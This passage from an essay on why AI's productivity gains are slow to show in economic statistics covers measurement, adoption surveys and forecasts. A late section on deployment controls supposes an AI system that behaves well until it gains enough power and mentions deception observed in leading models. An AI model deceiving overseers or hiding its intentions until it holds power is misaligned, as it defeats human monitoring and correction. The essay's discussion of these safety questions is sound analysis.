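With all the corrections combined, TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. On these estimates, the US economy had built trillions of dollars' worth of uncounted assets. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether this explained the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004, they found that their adjustment made the slowdown worse.

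| Average TFP growth (per cent a year) | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Adjusted for intangibles | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

The adjustment raises growth in both periods but adds more to the earlier one, when spending on software was accelerating. At the end of the 1990s, official figures understated productivity growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year because of software, compared with about 0.3 by the end of 2016. The result depends on the assumption that a dollar of computer capital always came with the same amount of hidden investment. If firms needed more reorganisation per dollar of computer capital after 2004, the adjusted slowdown would be smaller.

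Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether unmeasured investment in AI could already have been hiding growth in 2017. Annual GDP growth was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, a gap of about 107 billion dollars of output in 2017. An outside estimate put companies' recorded investment in AI at 26 to 39 billion dollars, so filling the gap would have required 2.70 to 4.10 dollars of unmeasured investment for each recorded dollar. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies had invested much less in AI. Even for 2017, the calculation probably overstates how much of the gap AI could explain, because unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only when it increases. Unmeasured investment of 107 billion dollars would explain that year's shortfall only if there had been almost none the year before.

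### Monopoly profits and optimism

The stock-market method assumes perfect competition and efficient share prices. But a company with market power, for example one whose customers cannot easily switch to a competitor, can charge more, so investors will pay more for its shares than its equipment is worth even if it has never improved a process. If such companies also tend to own a lot of computers, the method will treat their monopoly profits as a return on hidden assets. Those profits are not missing output, because customers have paid them in prices that statisticians already record.

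Optimism causes a similar problem. When investors expect too much of a technology, the estimated value of hidden assets rises with the share price, then falls in a crash even though firms have kept their know-how. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' yearly estimates of the R&D ratios vary substantially. Some of that variation may reflect real changes in what companies had built, but market valuations alone are not enough to distinguish those changes from shifts in investor mood. The method can also miss assets because it finds only those that tend to accompany recorded investment.

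The 15.9 per cent figure is therefore best read as the result of assuming a multiplier of 10, for which the evidence is imprecise. The evidence that some understatement occurred is stronger than the evidence for any particular size. Firms clearly spent time and money reorganising around computers, and official figures clearly left out most of the results.

The US pattern may not hold in other countries. According to a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, software spending may have caused US productivity growth to be greatly understated, but France and Japan show no J-curve because they digitalised less actively. If that is right, better accounting would widen the measured productivity gap between the United States and those countries.

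Economists can use purchase records instead of share prices to measure intangibles. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, used data on transactions between Belgian businesses to estimate what firms spent on software, R&D, design, training and organisation. Accountants often book such spending as a running cost. A furniture maker with sales of 100 euros might spend 40 on wood and 5 on a consultant who redesigns its workshop. Its accounts show 45 euros of inputs and no new asset, so it appears less productive than a competitor that did not redesign its workshop.

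Firms tend to make these purchases in bursts, so Bijnens and colleagues could compare productivity before and after a burst with productivity at other firms. They found that standard measures understated TFP by about 3 per cent over seven years, while measured TFP was growing by about 1 per cent a year. The error was largest in small and young firms and in those with little physical capital. Because the comparison relies on bursts of spending, the figure cannot be applied directly to the whole Belgian economy. The finding is consistent with other research that found J-curves inside factories, and it does not depend on investor sentiment.

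### AI in the national accounts

National accounts already include much of the money that companies spend on AI, but not under that name. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, explain the rules of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP figures. They use three invented cases:

- A telecoms company pays 100 dollars for a customer-service program that contains AI. The BEA records 100 dollars of investment in software.
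- The company develops the program itself. The BEA records 50 dollars of investment in R&D and 50 in software.
- A software firm pays 25 dollars to use an AI code generator for three months, and writes a program that it sells for 100 dollars. The BEA treats the 25 dollars as an intermediate input, meaning something used up in production. GDP rises by 100 dollars in all, of which 25 comes from the AI supplier and 75 from the software firm.

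The accounts measure the last case well because the firm makes a program, which counts as an asset. An insurer might instead use the same kind of licence to work out a better way of handling claims. The licence would again count as a cost, but neither the improved process nor the hours staff spent learning it would appear as investment. These uncounted investments are the part of AI investment most likely to cause a J-curve, since data centres, chips and purchased software are comparatively easy to count.

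International rules are changing, though not enough to fix this. Countries compile their national accounts under the System of National Accounts, guidelines agreed through the United Nations. The 2008 version, still in use, covers software and R&D but does not mention AI explicitly, according to the UK Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The 2025 version names AI systems as part of computer software and adds data to the list of assets, according to the OECD's *Investment*. The OECD does not expect figures on the new basis to cover enough countries for comparison until around 2030.

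A separate line for AI will show its share of software investment, but it will not add output that statisticians had already counted as software. Recognising data as an asset will add some output to the statistics. The OECD's list of assets under the new rules still omits staff training and firms' ways of organising work. Coyle and Poquiz likewise warn in *Making AI Count* that official data poorly reflect the changes AI makes to business processes and service quality.

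Some agencies are preparing separate accounts for AI in the meantime. The ONS plans one, and in June 2026 the BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. These statistics will cover AI production, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. They will help to show how much the AI industry adds to GDP, which is different from how much its customers gain.

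BEA economists have also looked for those gains indirectly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries in the top quarter of sectors by business AI use in 2022 with all other industries. In 2022 and 2023, TFP growth in the AI-intensive industries was about 2 percentage points a year higher than would be expected from their earlier trends and the experience of other industries. When the economists classified industries by AI use in 2018 instead, the difference was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

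AI is unlikely to have caused a difference of that size so early, because only about 5 per cent of businesses reported using or even testing it in 2022. If AI users produced a fifth of output in the AI-intensive industries, their productivity would have had to grow 10 percentage points a year faster than other companies' to raise the industry figure by 2 points. The group also includes companies that make AI, which Highfill and Samuels did not separate from companies that use it. They also note that errors in measuring inputs or outputs end up in TFP, so the estimate could contain the distortions that the J-curve describes. Their follow-up, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), found that AI-intensive industries also charged lower prices, partly because they spent less on labour and materials, which would fit a real gain in efficiency.

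### Uncounted gains and gains that have not happened

Measured productivity can stay flat because statisticians have failed to count a gain or because there has been no gain. Imagine two insurers that bought the same AI system and have seen no change in measured output per worker since. One has used the time saved on drafting to rebuild its claims process, which better accounts would count as output. At the other, most staff have never opened the system, so there is no gain to count. The J-curve model describes the first insurer, while the second has only an adoption gap.

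Unmeasured gains and gains that had not yet happened both contributed to the computer paradox of 1987. Highfill and Samuels estimate that economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal to US growth. Statisticians improved their methods during that time, and in 1999 the BEA began counting software as investment. But companies also began making and using far more computing equipment in the 1990s, so some of the growth that economists eventually found had not yet happened when Solow made his remark.

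Most of AI's shortfall in measured productivity in 2026 probably consists of gains that have not happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that most US firms used AI lightly or not at all. It judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and attributed the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes older than generative AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes the usual sequence for a general-purpose technology, in which it gets better and cheaper, then firms adopt it and invest, and only then does national productivity measurably rise. Firms that have barely started to use AI cannot have built much hidden capital around it. The minority that use it heavily are likely to be the exceptions, and hidden investment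 could grow quickly as more firms join them.

Economists could tell the two insurers apart by looking at how their staff spend their time and what they pay consultants to do. If many firms are devoting more and more hours to redesign, the productivity figures are probably too low. If they are not, the figures may be about right, and AI could still be capable of far more than anyone is using it for. Even perfect accounts would not show that unused capability, because they record only what firms have produced.

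## The case for a short delay

People who expect a short delay point out that an AI model runs on computers elsewhere and reaches offices through screens and internet connections they already have, whereas factory owners had to wait for power stations and new buildings before electric motors could change their work. They add that workers have taken up chatbots unusually fast, and that AI may eventually do much of the reorganising itself.

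### Software's head start

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier general-purpose technologies were slow to raise national productivity because the industries that made them started out tiny. Steam-engine production took about a century, until the 1860s, to reach 4 per cent of GDP. Software production is already about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies, so an improvement in how firms make software raises national productivity much more from the start.

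A technology's contribution to growth in output per hour can be divided into two parts. The *production effect* is productivity growth in the industry that makes the technology, multiplied by that industry's share of the economy. The *use effect* is growth in the amount of the technology per hour worked, multiplied by the share of national income that it earns for its owners. Between 1760 and 1800, productivity in making steam engines grew by about 3 per cent a year and the use of steam by about 4 per cent. But the industry's share of the economy was only 0.2 per cent and the owners' share of national income only 0.1 per cent, so steam added 0.002 × 3 + 0.001 × 4, or 0.01 percentage points a year.

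For US software between 2017 and 2024, the same calculation gives a result a hundred times as large. Productivity in the software industries grew by 5.6 per cent a year, and those industries made up about 6.3 per cent of the business economy, so the production effect was 0.37 points. Software capital per hour grew by nearly 10 per cent a year and earned 6.9 per cent of income, so the use effect was 0.67 points. The table compares software with the older technologies, although the shares come from different studies and are not strictly comparable.

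| Technology | Period | Share of production (%) | Share of income (%) | Contribution to growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1760–1800 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Steam | 1830–1860 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Information and communications technology, US | 1973–1995 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| Software, US | 2017–2024 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

Output per hour in US business outside farming grew by 0.8 per cent a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0 per cent a year from 2017 to 2024. Software's contribution to that growth rose from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, which accounts for half of the acceleration. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI is already visible in the productivity statistics.

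That conclusion depends on attributing all of software's contribution to AI. The category includes payroll programs and video-call services as well as language models, and the "software industries" include newspaper publishers because the statistics do not separate the two. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, when most of the period was over. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether advances in AI caused the acceleration. Half is therefore closer to an upper limit on AI's contribution through software than to an estimate of it.

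Software makers also accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the total gain. This share combines the production effect with about a third of the use effect, which came from software that the software industries themselves used. This is good evidence that software firms became better at making software, but weaker evidence that insurers or hospitals became better at using it. A large software sector also does not guarantee fast growth. Software already earned 4.9 per cent of business income in 2012–17, when productivity growth was at a historic low.

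For the future, Bontadini and colleagues widen the calculation from software to all intangible capital, on the view that AI will make design, marketing and research cheaper too. In their long-run model the extra growth in output per hour is:

*w* × *d* × (1 + 1/*s*)

Here *w* is the share of the economy that produces intangible capital, *d* is how many percentage points AI adds to productivity growth there relative to other sectors, and *s* is labour's share of income. The 1/*s* term appears because cheaper intangibles lead other firms to use more of them. The assumed values for the United States are 0.15, 2.5 and 0.6, which give 1 percentage point a year. For Europe, with *w* at 0.10 and *d* at 1, the result is about 0.3.

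Productivity growth in software outpaced the wider economy by 2.1 points a year before 2017 and by 4.7 points afterwards. The assumed 2.5 points rest on attributing the increase in this gap to generative AI, the same doubtful step as before. The model also has no timetable, so it supports a large eventual effect but doesn't show that the effect will come soon.

Their argument about speed rests instead on what they call existing "rails", which they expect to make the J-curve shallower than it was for steam or electricity. Google and Microsoft can add AI to office programs through an ordinary software update, and customers need no new machines. An update can put a drafting tool on every desk in an insurance company overnight, but the company still has to decide who may approve a claim, and that kind of change took up much of the time in the historical cases.

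### How quickly workers took it up

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed working-age Americans every quarter since August 2024. In their first survey, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 39 per cent of adults used generative AI. They compared this with about 20 per cent for the internet after two years and for personal computers after three. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their results, generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took.

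This is much faster than computers spread, but partly because generative AI takes less money and effort to try. An employer had to buy a personal computer, install it and usually train someone to use it. A worker can try a chatbot for free in a lunch break, and the survey counts anyone who answers yes to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31.0 per cent in late 2024 to 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 40.5 per cent in the latest survey, in August 2026. The surveys average about 4,500 respondents each, so sampling error alone would not usually produce a drop this large, though a change in who answered could also be responsible.

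Other surveys are inconclusive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* shows one series on work use already falling while Gallup's and the Bick team's were still rising. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August, but that poll also covers private use. Casual users at work may be dropping away while committed ones use AI more.

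*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In 80 per cent of occupations, and for 40 per cent of job tasks, at least one in five workers use generative AI, but in most of these fewer than half do. Workers with very similar jobs differ widely in their use of it, which suggests that many non-users could gain from tools their colleagues already have. Adoption is lower among firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts it at about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025, when about 41 per cent of workers were using generative AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few large firms employ a great many workers, but some of the workers using AI have probably taken it up without any plan by their employer.

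The time spent using AI matters more for productivity than the number of users. In August 2026 workers spent 5.3 per cent of all working hours using generative AI, and their answers imply that it saved 2.1 per cent of all hours, or about 24 minutes for each hour of use. If firms turned every saved minute into output, output per hour would be about 2 per cent higher than without AI. That would have added a little over half a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release.

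The time saved has to keep rising to keep adding to growth, and lately it has not. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in May workers used AI for 6.3 per cent of their hours and saved 2.2 per cent. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts use at 5.7 per cent of hours by mid-2025. On these numbers, workers spent no more of their time with AI in August 2026 than a year earlier, although the models had improved a great deal. However, the measure may miss work done by agents, because someone who gives an agent a long task and then attends a meeting has spent only a few minutes "using" AI.

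### AI as a remote employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest argument for a short delay in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). A chatbot, he argued, gives a firm little value until someone does the tedious work of connecting it to the firm's files, writing instructions and rearranging tasks so that the model can do its part. He expected later systems, perhaps by 2027, to be agents that work like remote employees. They would join the firm's messaging system, read its documents, ask questions and carry out projects lasting weeks. A firm could take on such an agent much as it takes on a person, using routines it already has.

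He also thought that firms would take longer to finish integrating the weaker systems than AI companies would take to build the stronger one, so the economic impact would arrive abruptly. Suppose an insurer needs two years to build software around today's model, which would cut its costs by 10 per cent. After eighteen months, a system arrives that needs little integration and cuts costs by 30 per cent. The insurer saves nothing for eighteen months and then makes a large saving, without ever getting the 10 per cent saving from the first system. A manager who foresees this has good reason to postpone the two-year project, which would further reduce AI's visible economic impact before the stronger system arrives.

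The history of telephone switching helps show why the form of the technology could matter. In the earlier example based on Feigenbaum and Gross's model, automating only the shared task saved 0.10 but lost the 0.15 benefit of matching methods, so the firm's cost rose from 0.85 to 0.90. An AI system that used the same forms, messages and files as the clerks might preserve that benefit. Automating one task would then lower the cost to 1 − 0.10 − 0.15, or 0.75. The first step would pay for itself, so the firm could automate one task at a time instead of all of them at once.

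Even so, a firm cannot absorb unlimited good employees. If an insurer hired a thousand excellent clerks on Monday, it would not settle ten times as many claims by Friday. It would need managers to assign the work, rules on who may see medical records, and enough claims to settle. Firms also trust new employees partly because they can be held responsible for mistakes, and would need some substitute for that accountability with AI. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for connecting software and rewriting procedures, and weaker for decisions about authority.

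AI models in late 2026 meet only part of his description. They can complete long software projects, but they fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. They are also much weaker at using a computer through its screen, which is a large part of many office jobs.

There is little direct evidence that agents are already doing the integration. AI News reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped originate the J-curve model, describes a small group of "power users" who automate whole processes with agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) writes that companies in his firm's network fix failed AI projects in weeks instead of years. Messer's firm sells AI to businesses, and neither account includes a count of firms or a comparison group. Even Messer expects the national payoff to take five to eight years,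 compared with fifteen for computers. Stronger evidence would be a fall in the staff hours that similar firms need to deploy each new generation of agents.

### The dispute over US productivity

Brynjolfsson claimed in February 2026 that productivity gains from AI had begun to appear. He estimated in the Financial Times that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026). Statisticians had revised job growth down by about 403,000, while he put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 per cent, and more output from fewer workers than expected means higher productivity. The Decoder reports that he believes the United States has moved past the first phase of the J-curve, in which firms restructure and train workers.

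Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed that weekend. He saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large US companies outside the seven biggest technology firms, according to Fortune (2026). He left open whether a J-curve was delaying AI's effect on the national figures.

Official data soon superseded one of Brynjolfsson's figures. The first official estimate, released on 20 February, put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist used that release to estimate productivity growth for the year at 1.9 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later put it at 2.1 per cent, in a release reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Productivity growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 per cent, which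 is more favourable to Brynjolfsson.

The most recent quarter looks stronger. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, though by only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates swing widely, and this one fell from 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 per cent in the fourth. Growth over a full year is steadier. It was 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

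| Period | Source | Productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Brynjolfsson, February 2026 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | The Economist, February 2026 | 1.9 |
| 2025, annual average | BLS | 2.1 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 to fourth quarter 2025 | BLS | 2.5 |
| Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | BLS | 2.1 |

A rate of 2.1 per cent is well above the weak rate of the 2010s and close to the long-run average of about 2 per cent. The rate did not rise further in the year when AI models improved most. Even the improvement on the 2010s has several possible causes besides AI.

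Changes in who is working can raise average output per hour without anyone becoming more productive. If 95 workers each produce 80 dollars an hour and five each produce 40, the average is 78. If the five leave, it rises to 80, a gain of 2.6 per cent. The Economist suggests that tighter immigration policy raised the average in this way by removing workers from farming and construction, and that a fall in temporary employment did too. The official figures exclude farms, so the loss of farm workers cannot explain them, but the loss of construction workers could explain part of them.

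In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration in productivity to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then to the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 per cent a year. Productivity had fallen during 2022, so some of that growth was cyclical recovery. The acceleration also began only weeks after ChatGPT's release, too early for chatbots to have changed much. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown by 2.2 per cent a year over the business cycle that began at the end of 2019.

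In late 2026 firms were hiring little while demand stayed strong. The economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed high productivity to solid output and slow growth in hours worked, and did not mention AI. One of them thought productivity might be even higher if more people were changing jobs, because people often find work that suits them better when they move. A wide gap between output and employment growth is also not unusual. According to The Economist, the gap was at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

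Investment is the hardest rival explanation to separate from AI, because much of it is investment in AI. Data centres add to GDP while companies build them, before any customer has gained from the models they will run. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related spending accounted for roughly 90 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That probably overstates their part, since the United States imports much of the equipment and GDP excludes imports. The article also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco which found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after removing the effect of such investment. If so, AI was raising output mainly through this investment and hardly at all through its use.

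The Economist combined the growth in hours spent with AI and the efficiency gains found in studies of particular tasks, and estimated that AI use added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the previous year. It considers even this too generous, because the calculation assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. Brynjolfsson also cautions that it will take more periods of sustained growth to establish a trend.

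An effect that small is hard to detect in national figures. If productivity growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its average over *n* years has a standard error of 1/√*n* percentage points. A lasting rise of half a point would take 16 years to reach two standard errors, and economists would still have to rule out other causes. A rise of two points would take one year. The figures up to late 2026 are therefore compatible with a modest gain from AI or with none, but they do not yet show the abrupt jump that Aschenbrenner expects, which would be hard to miss.

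## The case that slow adoption gives society time

If AI changes the economy over decades, people will encounter many of its problems while they are still small enough to fix. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect its effects to spread about as slowly as those of earlier general-purpose technologies. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. "Normal" does not mean minor, since they also apply the word to electricity and the internet.

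### Four stages and their speed limits

In their account, a better model changes little by itself. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan's slides on the essay list a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
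| Products | AI code editor | Trials of how much users gain | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects however fast methods improve, so their argument depends little on the obstacles to new methods. Products take longer to develop than methods because developers often have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not let cars crash in order to learn. Mistakes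 in customer service do less harm than crashes but still do some, and much of a firm's know-how is unwritten. Developers may therefore have to repeat the loop in each industry, or even in each company.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying a product from relying on it. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The share of working hours has since risen to 5.3 per cent.

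Adaptation is the slowest stage. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that it takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering. He estimated that coding is perhaps a third of software engineering. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. His main precedent is the 40 years that factories took to reorganise around electricity, although the delay after the first large gains was nearer two decades.

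Organisations adopt AI most slowly where it could seriously harm people. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety concerns, since it is hard to foresee how a more complex model will fail. One example is a hospital tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already suspected an infection.

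Narayanan and Kapoor expect such uses to stay slow and want regulators to keep them slow where necessary. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation, as Steve Newman points out in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay. The delay could be shorter if governments and firms choose differently.

### Capability and reliability

The essay also claims that benchmarks overstate how useful models are. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of people who take the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge, and lawyers also have to judge what to argue and how. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gap is typical, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work.

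A model may also be capable of a task without being reliable at it. Suppose two AI agents each handle 70 per cent of an insurer's claims correctly. Agent A always succeeds with the same 70 kinds of claim out of 100, so the insurer can give it those and leave the rest to staff. Agent B has a 30 per cent chance of failing on any claim, so staff have to check everything it does. If each agent attempts every claim five times, A gets 70 per cent right all five times, and B gets about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). Narayanan said in his keynote that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

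His team measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, recognised their own mistakes and failed in ways that people could undo. Across models from three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

On this reading, some of the capability that seems hidden does not exist. The insurer in the earlier example saved more time on review and approval than on drafting. If its AI system made mistakes as unpredictably as agent B, the insurer could not safely shorten review, however well it reorganised. Its adoption gap would then be smaller than we would estimate from the system's test score.

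An unreliable model is more useful when its answers are easy to check. A computer can check many programs and formal proofs automatically, so a user can let a model try repeatedly and discard the failures. If each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts produce at least one correct answer 97 per cent of the time. The true figure is lower because real attempts often share the same mistake, but an unreliable model can still be very useful for this kind of work. Unreliability is a much bigger obstacle where only an experienced person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

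### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects small gains for a related reason, which is that AI will affect few tasks profitably and save a modest amount on each. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how gains in one part of an economy add up:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

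He starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Two early experiments, with customer-service staff and professional writers, suggest an average saving of 27 per cent on labour. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the saving on total costs is about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

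Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an earlier draft, lowered its estimate from 0.71 per cent to less than 0.55 per cent after allowing for harder tasks. But other plausible inputs make the estimate much higher.

| Assumptions | Tasks affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
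|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms use AI for every task it could help with | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The same, with savings twice as large | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

The 23 per cent comes from research on computer vision, and the 27 per cent from experiments with language models from early 2023 or earlier. Both could be far too low for the agents of late 2026. The survey by Bick and colleagues found that AI was already saving 2.1 per cent of working hours by August 2026. Acemoglu's method would convert this into a cost saving of about 1.1 per cent, more than his forecast for the whole decade. Either his estimate is too low or firms are failing to turn much of the saved time into output.

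The formula also counts only savings on existing kinds of work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research, which could raise productivity growth year after year. The estimate is a forecast of realised impact, and its 23 per cent factor already allows for limited adoption, so a low result does not mean that the models can do little.

### Power, deployment and feedback

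Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to safety. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but think people can still decide how much power to give a system. An insurer could let the same model recommend payments, make payments of up to 500 dollars, or control the company's bank account. The model is equally capable in each case, but a mistake or an attack could do far more damage if the model controls the account.

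Most of the controls they favour therefore apply at deployment. A firm can restrict a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when losses pass a limit. They do not recommend having a person approve every action, because they think the person would end up approving actions without scrutiny or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor.

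Gradual deployment also lets people learn from failures. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted a similar system with anything important. In a real case, regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market fall in which automated trading may have played a part.

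This argument assumes that a system's behaviour in minor jobs is a good guide to its behaviour in major ones. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every early test. Feedback is therefore a good safeguard against mistakes that start small, but a poor one against failures that appear only when the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They also say that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs, whereas *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, calls for urgent technical progress on making AI systems act as people intend.

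### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI) and concentrate on resilience (the capacity to deal with harm). They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. Training models to refuse offers little protection, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

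They also think nonproliferation would fail suddenly. Knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher. If someone then stole or leaked a restricted model, society would face it without having built other defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and conclude that restrictions can give society only that much extra time.

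The May essay does not oppose every restriction. It calls US export controls on chips "a modest intervention" and accepts that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. It argues that measures need stronger justification if they act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies instead of wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. As a warning, it cites the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which court rulings and executive action eventually reversed. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

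Extra time is useful only if governments use it to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulated procedure. Slow institutions delay preparation for AI's effects as well as the effects themselves.

### Reckless adoption and better models

Newman suggests that nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries may adopt AI quickly and outcompete cautious rivals, and that people may be tempted to drop oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been careful and leads the market, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. But car crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace and competition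 from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms.

Some organisations have adopted AI too quickly. New York City deployed a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan said in his keynote that many companies had rushed to automate processes with agents before discovering the costs. These failures came to light, as the feedback argument predicts, but they also show that organisations sometimes deploy AI before it is reliable. The essay excludes military AI. In Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI With Arvind Narayanan*, an interviewer asked whether a race with China could override the usual constraints on deployment, and Narayanan called it "absolutely something to worry about".

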